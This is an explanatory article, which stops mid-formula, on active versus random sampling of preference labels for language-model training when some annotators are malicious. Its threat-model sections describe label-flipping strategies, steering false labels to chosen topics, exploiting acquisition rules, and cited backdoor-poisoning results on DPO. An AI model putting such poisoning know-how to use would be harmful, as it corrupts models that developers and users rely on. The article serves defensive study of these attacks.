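# Active or Random Sampling of Preference Labels When Some Annotators Are Malicious

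## Preference labels, ways of choosing pairs, and malicious annotators

Active preference learning is a group of methods for training language models with fewer human judgements. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Collecting these preference labels at scale is expensive. Random sampling draws the pairs blindly from a large pool. Active selection uses a partly trained model to rank the candidate pairs and sends annotators only the top-ranked ones. This can save labels, but it also raises a security problem, because some annotators may answer falsely on purpose and the ranking affects how much their answers count.

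A preference label is one annotator's judgment of which of two responses is better. The annotator often marks a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B before training. The annotator may be a contractor, an ordinary user or another language model.

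### From labels to a trained model

Most of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that an honest annotator chooses A over B, called the honest preference rate $p$, depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, $p$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so roughly 73 of every 100 honest annotators would choose A. A difference of 3 gives a $p$ of about 0.95, and a difference of zero gives exactly 0.5.

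A near-tie is a pair whose honest preference rate is close to one half. Near-ties seem to be common. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the annotations are ties in a slightly trimmed version of MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotations each.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation to a complex feedback process. If lawyers prefer A and everyone else prefers B, one score per response can record only the average of the two groups' preferences.

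A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r$, for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the labels. The developer then tunes the language model that writes the responses to produce ones with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

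*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that drops the separate reward model. DPO keeps the same loss but computes the reward from the language model itself. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. Training on each label then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

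With either method, the loss gives labels unequal weight. The weight on a label is $\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})$, using the model's current rewards. If the model scores A above B by 3, a label for A gets a weight of about 0.05 and a label for B gets about 0.95. The label that contradicts the model's confident prediction here gets about twenty times the weight of the one that confirms it.

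### The labelling loop

Under random sampling, a developer can buy all the labels at once and then train. Active selection needs a loop, which *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sets out as an algorithm. The developer starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and an initial model, uses the model to score the pairs, sends the best-scoring batch to annotators, adds their answers to the dataset and retrains. The retrained model then scores candidates for the next batch, and the loop repeats until the money runs out.

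Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, applied active selection to DPO. In every round they drew a large random set of prompts, generated two responses to each with the latest model, ranked the resulting pairs and labelled only those at the top. They then retrained from the original weights on all the labels collected so far. Chance therefore affects which pairs enter the ranking, but not which of them are labelled.

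In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), thirty open-weight models supply the responses. Every prompt gets one comparison, and the selection rule decides which two responses the judge compares.

Human labels arrive in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers a batch each week for about six weeks, and high-demand work such as mathematics has to be booked weeks ahead. A buyer who retrains after each delivery therefore gets about six rounds of labeling and retraining.

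### Rules for choosing the next pairs

Random sampling gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being chosen, regardless of what the current model has learned. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, such as topics or languages, and the buyer sets how many pairs to draw at random from each. Researchers use it when they need to cover every group. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled a stratified sample of 320 responses, spanning models, tasks and domains, to check an automated judge.

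Active selection ranks the candidates by a formula, the acquisition rule. Published rules fall mostly into three families.

**The most uncertain pair.** This rule picks the pairs for which $\hat p$, the model's current estimate of $p$, is closest to one half. These are also the pairs with the highest entropy. An estimate of one half can have two causes. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Truong, distinguishes between uncertainty from a lack of data, which more labels can remove, and randomness in the answers themselves, which they cannot. If honest people split evenly on a pair, $\hat p$ should stay at one half, and the rule may keep requesting labels for pairs like it.

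**The pair that most reduces parameter uncertainty.** These rules are meant to distinguish the two causes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes one such rule, which picks the query whose label gives the most information about the reward model's parameters. In an example from Truong, two plausible versions of a model predict 0.6 and 0.8 for one item, and 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The most-uncertain rule picks the second item because its average prediction, 0.45, is closer to one half. The information rule picks the first because the two versions disagree more about it, so a label there does more to show which version is right.

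Shen and colleagues use an older tool from the statistics of experimental design, D-optimality, which shrinks the volume of the region in which the parameters plausibly lie. When the developer adds a single pair to an existing dataset and treats the reward as linear in the network's last layer, the calculation reduces to something simple. With $u$ for the standard error of the predicted reward gap, the rule ranks pairs by

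$$\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,u^2$$

A pair scores well if the model's estimate of its gap is poor and the answer is not a foregone conclusion.

Muldrew and colleagues prefer pairs with a large absolute difference between the two predicted rewards, because the weights in the loss make the correction large when the model is confident and wrong. Melikidze and colleagues also favour large gaps, but because they hypothesise that a language model learns more from the difference between two responses than from the quality of either. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the two responses whose gap could be largest given the current uncertainty. Their other rule, double reverse Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible reward for every response and pairs the highest draw with the lowest.

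Researchers disagree about whether it is more useful to label close pairs or pairs with a large gap. Shen and colleagues compare a large-gap query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, likewise treat near-ties as the informative pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Zhao and Jun want a model that identifies the better response in every pair, however close. Melikidze and colleagues also want data that train a language model to write better answers, and pairs with a clear contrast may be more useful for that than close ones.

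Zhao and Jun also propose a compromise between the first two families. They put a confidence interval around each predicted gap and measure how far the interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero. A pair whose interval lies entirely above zero needs no more labels, even if the interval is wide, because the winner is already clear.

### Five pairs, four different choices

The table gives illustrative numbers for a pool of five pairs and a reward model trained on a few hundred labels, mostly about everyday matters. A positive gap means the model favours the response named first. The last column applies Zhao and Jun's measure with an interval of two standard errors on each side.

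| Pair | Predicted gap | Standard error $u$ | $\hat p$ | $\hat p(1-\hat p)u^2$ | $2u$ minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two similar soup recipes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| B: two answers on inheritance tax | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.206 | 0.8 |
| C: a right and a wrong answer to a sum | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.016 | −1.8 |
| D: a guarded answer and a refusal on a drug dose | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.150 | 1.1 |
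| E: a long and a short cover letter | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.037 | −0.5 |

The most-uncertain rule selects A for labeling, which is probably a poor choice because the standard error is small and the recipes look like a real near-tie. The parameter-uncertainty rule selects B, because the model has little data on tax and its estimate could be badly off. The large-gap rule selects C. Zhao and Jun's rule selects D, where the model is furthest from determining which response wins.

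No rule selects E, but random sampling would draw it one time in five. If the buyer instead sorted the pool into everyday topics (A, C and E) and professional ones (B and D) and drew one pair at random from each group, E's chance would rise to one in three, and B and D would each have a one in two chance.

### Label flips and honest disagreement

In a label flip, an annotator deliberately marks as better the response that an honest annotator would have marked as worse. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) define this formally in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The attacker picks at most $K$ of the $N$ labelled pairs in a dataset and swaps the winner and loser in each, leaving the prompts and responses unchanged. The corruption count $C$, the total number of labels the attacker falsifies, is therefore at most $K$. Yang and colleagues distinguish these flips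 from random noise caused by mistakes and limited expertise, because a targeted attacker chooses which labels to reverse in order to steer the trained model toward particular behaviour.

Honest annotators also often contradict one another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzes MultiPref, in which two screened experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the items. Even on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound because unanimous items are easier. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 randomly chosen pairs.

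People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it gives a rough idea of how noisy the labels are. If each answer independently favoured one of the responses with a fixed probability, a repeat rate of 68% would imply a probability of about 0.8.

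Much of this disagreement has ordinary causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces it to length, formatting, personal taste and differing views about when a model should refuse a request. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats disagreement on subjective tasks as a reproducible signal about people that a model should learn.

A single label rarely exposes a malicious annotator. On a pair with $p = 0.7$, 30 in 100 honest annotators choose the less popular response, so a malicious annotator's flipped label looks the same as theirs. At $p = 0.95$ only 5 in 100 do, so a label for the less popular response is worth checking.

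### Malicious share, label budget and targeting

The risk to a buyer from flipped labels depends on three quantities. The first is the malicious share, $m$, the fraction of labels that come from annotators who want to mislead the learner. Because $m$ is a share of labels rather than of annotators, if the only malicious account supplies 5% of the labels, $m$ is 0.05 however many honest annotators there are.

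The label budget, $n$, is the number of labels that the buyer will pay for. The number of falsified labels, $C$, can be at most $mn$, where $m$ is the malicious share. With 20,000 labels and a malicious share of 1%, the attacker can falsify at most 200.

Targeting is the attacker's ability to get malicious labels onto particular pairs or topics. It ranges from a contractor who labels whatever pairs are assigned to someone who can see or guess the next query. Without targeting, those 200 false labels make up about 1% of the labels on every topic. If the attacker can place all of them on one topic that accounts for 1,000 of the 20,000 labels, a fifth of that topic's labels are false. Under active sampling, anyone who can roughly reproduce the model's scores can guess which of the five pairs above comes next, while under random sampling any guess has a one-in-five chance of being right.

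Active selection is meant to reach the same accuracy as random sampling with fewer labels, and Melikidze and colleagues report needing up to six times fewer. But it may also give each malicious label more influence and make the queried pairs easier to predict. Is the reduction in labels worth these risks for a given share of malicious annotators, label budget and degree of targeting?

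## Estimating how many labels active selection saves

Active selection is worth its security risks only if it saves labels. Published results range from a sixfold saving to none, and some active rules do worse than random sampling. A buyer therefore needs to estimate the saving for their own task.

The saving factor, $s$, compares how many labels each rule needs to reach the same accuracy $a$:

$$s(a) = \frac{n_{\text{random}}(a)}{n_{\text{active}}(a)}$$

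Researchers more often report the fraction of labels saved, $f$, which converts to the saving factor as $s = 1/(1-f)$. A 33% saving gives a factor of about 1.5, 50% gives 2, and 68% gives 3.1. A factor below 1 means the active rule needs more labels than random sampling.

### Measuring the saving

Estimating the saving requires a learning curve for each selection rule, showing accuracy against the number of labels. The cheapest way to get both curves is to replay an existing dataset. The buyer takes pairs that people have already labelled, hides the labels, and reveals each one only when the rule selects that pair. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, retraining from scratch after every batch so that one round's model did not influence the next.

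The active and random runs should differ only in the sampling rule, with the same pool, starting model, training settings and test pairs. The test pairs should be a random sample, because pairs chosen by the active rule would not represent the pool. The buyer could use an audit sample, which is a set of randomly drawn pairs that trusted annotators label and the buyer uses only for checking.

The table gives illustrative curves, averaged over five seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data, so repeating the run with several seeds shows how much of any difference between the curves is due to chance.

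| Labels | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 71% | 72% |
| 16,000 | 73% | 73.2% |

Random sampling needs 4,000 labels to reach 68%. The active curve passes 68% halfway between its readings at 2,000 and 4,000. If accuracy rises steadily with each doubling, halfway means half a doubling, or about 2,800 labels, so $s$ is about 1.4. At 73% the same calculation gives 16,000 labels against about 14,300, and $s$ is only 1.1. The buyer should therefore read the saving at the accuracy they actually want. (Experiments on tabular data, which come later, also show the saving shrinking as the budget grows.)

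Suppose single runs vary by about one percentage point from seed to seed. With five seeds per rule, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. At 68%, where both curves climb four points per doubling of labels, 0.6 points is about a sixth of a doubling, so the true factor could easily be 1.3 or 1.6. Between 8,000 and 16,000 labels, the random curve climbs only two points, so 0.6 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. That is more than the estimated saving at 73%, so we can't tell from the pilot whether active selection saves any labels there.

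The curves count training labels but not validation labels. Melo and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking against 33,083 labelled validation pairs, more than the roughly 24,000 training labels their curves cover. A buyer who pays for validation labels under either rule should add them to both totals. If random sampling needs 6,000 training labels, active selection needs 4,000, and each needs 2,000 more for validation, the saving factor falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

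Other researchers report a higher score at a fixed budget. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, choose pairs by how large a training update they can expect from the label, relative to how much the update depends on the answer. They report win rates up to 5% above the baseline's while using less than 18% of the available pairs. The 18% is the size of the budget, so it doesn't mean that they saved 82% of the labels. Converting a gain of $g$ points into a saving factor requires the slope of the random curve. If random sampling gains $h$ points per doubling of the budget, then roughly

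$$s \approx 2^{\,g/h}$$

If active selection scores two points higher than random sampling, it cuts the labels needed by a factor of 2 where random sampling gains two points per doubling of labels, but by a factor of 16 where random sampling gains only half a point. Very large savings can therefore be a sign that the random sampling curve has flattened.

### Where a saving can come from

Zhao and Jun analyse a toy case in which active selection can save many labels. There are $d$ unrelated pairs, so a label on one gives no information about the others. All but one have a reward gap of 1, and the last has a small gap, $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed to find the better response in a pair is proportional to the inverse square of its gap. A rule that spreads labels almost evenly has to give every pair about as many as the hardest one needs, or about $d/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Zhao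 and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their winners are clear, so it needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$.

With 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, random sampling needs 10,000 labels and active selection needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if all 100 pairs had the small gap, both would need 10,000. Active selection saves labels when the pool mixes easy and hard pairs and the model can tell them apart early.

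Their guarantee for more general pools extends this idea. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and its leading term grows in proportion to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{v_\lambda(z)}{g(z)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair, $g(z)$ is the true reward gap of pair $z$, and $v_\lambda(z)$ measures how imprecisely that allocation estimates the gap. The pair with the worst ratio determines the total. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to finish by collecting a new label for every query in its main rounds, because the confidence bound holds only if earlier answers did not influence which pairs it uses.

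Ji, He and Gu (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* that their algorithm needs on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero gap, across all prompts, between the best response and another response to the same prompt. The bound does not grow with the number of prompts because the algorithm skips a pair when its uncertainty about the pair is below a threshold.

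Halving the smallest gap quadruples the bound, however. Near-ties are common in preference data, so a real pool could have a tiny $\Delta$ and a bound far larger than any budget. The proof also assumes a linear reward. Neither result gives a saving factor for a real purchase, though both indicate what to look for in a pool. (A later section covers the theoretical limits on savings.)

### Savings when training a reward model

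Melo and colleagues drew real human labels from a pool of 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries. They trained small networks on top of a frozen language model and measured the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the trained model gives more probability to the choices people made. Their method, BAL-PM, needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling when tested on held-out Reddit pairs and about 68% fewer when tested on summaries of news articles.

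Those two figures are saving factors of 1.5 and 3.1, both from the same set of purchased labels. The method selected labels only from the Reddit pool, and the 2,284 news pairs were used only to test performance on unfamiliar material. The saving factor can therefore double depending on which test matters to the buyer.

BAL-PM adds a bonus for variety to the information rule described earlier. Without the bonus, the rule scores each pair separately and can fill a batch with near-duplicates, because it ignores how much their answers will overlap. Melo and colleagues say that the plain information rule did no better than random selection in an earlier attempt to use it on preference data.

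Melikidze and colleagues found a similar saving on a different dataset. A reward model trained on about 40,000 actively selected pairs matched the benchmark score that otherwise took the full set of 60,000, a factor of 1.5. In the main comparison, their DeltaUCB rule raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.339 over the untrained model, against 0.278 for random sampling. They treat differences of 0.02 as significant. But in a separate check with five seeds, DeltaUCB's average gain was only 0.282, with a standard deviation of 0.011, which is close to random sampling's gain in the main comparison. Seed noise is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The two experiments probably used different settings, in which case the advantage over random sampling depends on tuning.

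Tuning an active selection rule can use up labels, because each setting selects different pairs, which then need their own labels. Melikidze and colleagues had a language model score every response in advance, so they could try another setting without paying for more labels. Someone buying human labels would have to pay for the new pairs each time.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and five seeds, with existing reward models in place of annotators. With their D-optimality rules, the models learned to rank responses from fewer labels than with the other methods, and results varied less between runs. Zhao and Jun averaged 50 runs on a public set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their rule beat random sampling and four other methods. D-optimality did well early and then stalled, while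 the most-uncertain rule lagged early and nearly caught up later. Both groups show curves rather than a count of labels saved. Some of the curves cross, so the order of the methods depends on the number of labels, which is another reason to measure at the intended budget.

Shen and colleagues also found that their rules did better with smaller batches. They tested batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, Zhao and Jun used 50, and Melikidze and colleagues used 64 prompts. A buyer who receives 20,000 labels in six weekly deliveries would have batches of about 3,300. A pilot that uses much smaller batches than the vendor will deliver could easily overstate the number of labels saved.

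The saving may also be smaller with human annotators. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between human labellers at 60% to 75%, and simulated annotators can be much more consistent. Their result shows that a saving with human labels is possible, but a pilot with simulated annotators is weak evidence of such a saving.

### Savings when training the language model directly

The largest reported savings are for DPO. Ji and colleagues applied a practical version of their algorithm to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The algorithm used about half of the labels, and the resulting model still scored 0.35% higher on a group of standard benchmarks than one trained with ordinary DPO.

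That is a saving factor of about 2, but selection may not account for all of it. When the model was already confident about a pair, the method trained on the model's own guess instead of a human label. To measure how much selection contributes, a buyer should also train on human labels for a random half of the pairs and the model's guesses for the rest.

Melikidze and colleagues found a larger saving. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their selected pairs scored higher than models trained on 60,000 random pairs, averaged over tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat. The saving factor is therefore at least 6 at the score that random sampling reached with 60,000 pairs. It can't be calculated for the higher scores that their selection rules reached, because random sampling never reached those scores.

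The older rules tested did worse than random sampling. One of them, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible sets of rewards and picks the best response under each. It raised the average score by 0.023, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.127 for a reversed version that picks the apparent best and worst responses. Double Thompson sampling tended to pair two excellent responses. On the judge's five-point scale, its winning and losing responses averaged 4.86 and 4.58, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 for random pairs and 4.75 and 1.97 for the reversed version. Active selection rules can therefore have saving factors well above or well below 1 on the same prompts.

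One of their baselines uses no annotators, so malicious ones can't falsify its labels. It pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a model about fifty times larger and always marks the larger model's response as better. With DPO, this raised the average score by 0.137, slightly more than any active rule did. It was much worse than random sampling for training a reward model, and it did poorly with two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer who wants to use DPO on ordinary tasks should try it before buying labels.

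### A large test that found no saving

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares random sampling with a version of the active selection rule from Muldrew and colleagues. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt. The active rule keeps the prompts for which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the response pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. Random sampling draws from the same kind of pool.

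The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The judges that supplied labels ranged from a weak reward model to three sizes of GPT-5. With three seeds per setting, the experiments measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. They also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

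Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the count alone does not prove that random sampling is better. But random sampling came out ahead in all six combinations that used a GPT-5 judge:

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
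| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.534 | 0.491 |

A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement over the starting model, so with the full-size GPT-5 judge the active rule gained nothing from its labels. Both rules had the same label budget, so the results show which rule did better at that budget but do not give a saving factor. If more labels normally help, doing worse at the same budget implies a factor below 1.

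Active selection also took about 20.2 times as long as random sampling, at 180.93 seconds against 8.95 for one cycle of selecting and training on one GPU. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, but how much it matters depends on who supplies the labels. Over a thousand cycles, active selection would add about 48 hours of GPU time. That probably costs little compared with thousands of expert judgements, but it may cost more than all the labels if a cheap language model supplies them.

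Active selection showed its clearest benefit in a fragile case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. Random sampling cut the model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection barely changed it. With the first judge, the spread between seeds is consistent with one run in three collapsing and the other two being fine. In one reported collapse, the model gave only empty responses, yet its win rate rose above 0.70, so a buyer who measured savings by win rate alone would have counted that run as a success.

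Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs in fragile settings. Their instruction-following results make it doubtful that this protection holds generally. With the weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random sampling.

They also acknowledge that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, one acquisition rule, and prompts from two public collections. Active selection could help even less with larger models, or those models could behave differently.

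### Why the results differ

| Work | Pairs come from | Labels come from | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, Reddit test | Fixed pool | People | 1.5 |
| Melo and colleagues, news test | Fixed pool | People | 3.1 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | Thirty models | Language model | 1.5 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | Thirty models | Language model | At least 6 |
| Ji and colleagues, DPO | Fixed pool | Existing dataset | About 2 |
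| Oh and colleagues, DPO | The model in training | Reward and language models | Not measured; often below 1 |

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that modern base models already have most of the knowledge they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. The second is that fresh responses from the current model are useful enough that training on a random pair helps about as much as training on a selected one.

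The strength of the base model can't fully explain the difference, because Melikidze and colleagues found a large saving even when starting from an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The label budget doesn't explain it either, since their advantage appeared at 5,000 to 10,000 pairs and Oh and colleagues used about as many.

The source of the responses is a more likely cause. Melikidze and colleagues drew on thirty models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so a rule that favors large differences in quality had many to choose from. Oh and colleagues drew every response from one small model, whose answers to a given prompt probably differ much less. A fixed pool isn't necessarily better than fresh responses, but a varied pool gives the rule more large differences to choose from.

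The acquisition rules differ too, although both favour large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues estimated quality with an ensemble built on an existing reward model, so their selection benefited from preference data that someone else had already collected. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that relies on the reward implied by the model being trained, and early in training that estimate may be too poor to identify useful pairs. A buyer in a specialist field with no good reward model is closer to the situation Oh and colleagues tested, and has less reason to expect a sixfold saving.

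Until a pilot gives a better number, 1.5 is a reasonable guess for a reward model trained on a fixed pool, and 1 for DPO on the model's own responses. A higher guess needs evidence from the buyer's own pool.

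## Describing what the attacker can do

"One percent of the labels are malicious" could describe several attackers, some far more dangerous than others. Before comparing sampling rules, the buyer should write a threat model, a short statement of what the attacker wants and can do. It should cover whether the attacker controls a share of the labels or a fixed number, whether they see the queried pair before answering, and whether they can choose which pairs get false labels.

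### A share of the labels or a fixed number

If one of a hundred contractors is malicious and they all do equal amounts of work, 1% of the labels come from the malicious contractor, however many the buyer orders. An outsider with fifty fake accounts and a daily limit on each can supply only a fixed number of labels, so a smaller order gives this attacker a larger share. Two hundred false labels are 1% of 20,000, but 1.5% of the 13,300 labels that would be enough at a saving factor of 1.5.

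There may also be a limit on how many answers the attacker can alter about each pair. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, distinguish the total number of answers an attacker alters from the number altered about any one item. They point out that no algorithm can cope with an attacker who can alter every answer about an item. If the buyer pays for only one label per pair and that label is false, there is no other evidence about the pair. Buying five labels per pair, each from a different person, limits a lone attacker to one of the five, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many pairs.

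### What the attacker sees before answering

Annotators read both responses before they answer, so a malicious one can lie about a few pairs and answer honestly on the rest. A strong adversary sees the queried pair and the honest answer before deciding whether to falsify that answer. A malicious contractor sees these only for their own assignments, while someone who intercepts answers on their way to the buyer sees them for every query and can save false labels for the queries where they do the most damage.

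Some attackers use no information about the pairs, such as a script that reverses a random tenth of the labels in a file. At the other extreme, many studies of fixed datasets assume an attacker who can read the whole labelled dataset before choosing what to change. No annotator in an active loop can do that, because the later queries depend on labels that nobody has given yet.

### Steering false labels to chosen pairs

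The simplest way for a malicious contractor to target a topic is to choose which tasks to label. A contractor who can skip tasks until a tax question comes up could put all their false labels on tax, whereas random assignment would spread them thinly over every topic.

On open platforms, a visitor can achieve a similar effect by repeatedly requesting comparisons and voting only when a relevant one appears.

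An attacker may also exploit the acquisition rule. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classification. The attacker knew the current model and added images to the unlabelled pool, altered so that the model would be uncertain about them and the active rule would select them. Although the annotators labelled everything honestly, the trained model misclassified images carrying a hidden pattern up to 94% of the time, after the attacker altered only 0.5% to 1% of the pool.

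Those percentages understate the attacker's presence in the training data. The learner labelled only 10% of the pool, so if it had picked every altered image, an attacker who altered 1% of the pool would have accounted for 10% of the new labels. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with preference pairs. The risk is most plausible where the public supplies prompts or responses for the pool.

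The table gives starting points for a threat model.

| Attacker | Limit on false labels | Sees the pair first? | Way of aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with assigned pairs | Share of labels | Yes | Lies only on useful assignments |
| Contractor who chooses tasks | Share of labels | Yes | Picks the topic |
| Voter on an open platform | Number of accounts and votes | Yes | Keeps trying until a useful pair appears |
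| Someone who intercepts answers | Total number, or number per pair | Yes, with the honest answer | Waits for useful queries |
| Someone who adds items to the pool | Number of items | No | Makes items the rule will select |

### Reversing honest answers or always backing one side

The threat model should also specify how the attacker answers. A *reverser* gives the opposite of an honest annotator's answer. A *partisan* always votes for the response that suits the attacker, such as one that recommends a particular product, even when the other response is better.

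Suppose a share $p$ of honest annotators would choose response A, and a share $m$ of all annotators is malicious. If the attacker is a reverser, the expected share of labels for A is $(1-m)p + m(1-p)$. If the attacker is a partisan, it is $(1-m)p + m$ when the attacker wants A and $(1-m)p$ when the attacker wants B. The table uses $m = 10\%$.

| Honest share for A | Reverser | Partisan for A | Partisan for B |
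|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% | 66% | 73% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% | 91% | 81% |

A reverser has no effect on an exact tie, because reversing a 50/50 label leaves it 50/50. On other pairs, the reverser pulls the result towards one half but can't change the winner on average while $m$ is below one half on that pair. A partisan moves the tie by five points, always in the same direction, so the effect can build up across many similar pairs. The choice between the two behaviours therefore matters a great deal for any sampling rule that favours near-ties, as the calculation of harm will show.

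The behaviours also lead to different corruption counts. A reverser falsifies every label they give, while a partisan for A falsifies only the labels where their honest answer would have been B. If the honest share for A is 90%, that is one label in ten.

In poisoning studies on fixed datasets, the attacker often combines the two behaviours by reversing recorded labels only on pairs where this serves a particular goal.

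### How few false labels have mattered in fixed datasets

The lowest figure for DPO comes from *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which tested backdoor attacks on three models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. A backdoor attack teaches a model to behave badly when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough for the attack to work. Earlier attacks on PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model against a separate reward model, needed at least 4%, or about 1,700 pairs in a dataset of this size.

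It would be easy to conclude that DPO is eight times as fragile as PPO, but the results for Llama 2 suggest that the choice of pairs explains most of the difference. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average ratings were:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
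| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

An attacker who poisoned pairs at random needed 4% of the data to reach the rating that an attacker who chose the pairs reached with 0.5%. DPO seems more vulnerable than PPO in this respect, because earlier work on PPO found no comparable gain from choosing which pairs to poison.

These figures don't apply directly to malicious annotators. A backdoor attack changes the prompt as well as the label, and an annotator normally can't edit prompts. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing prompts, the attack was much weaker. Poisoning a chosen 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, so targeting roughly halved the number of flips needed instead of cutting it eightfold.

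The attacker in that study also needed a model already trained on the clean data to choose which pairs to target. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and even Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An outsider who doesn't know which model the buyer is training would probably lose much of the benefit of targeting.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a minimum number of flips for a simplified form of DPO, in which the model's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at the model the attacker wants. The gradient shows how strongly honest data would pull training away from that model. An attacker who needs to cancel this pull to within $\varepsilon$ must make at least

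$$C \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

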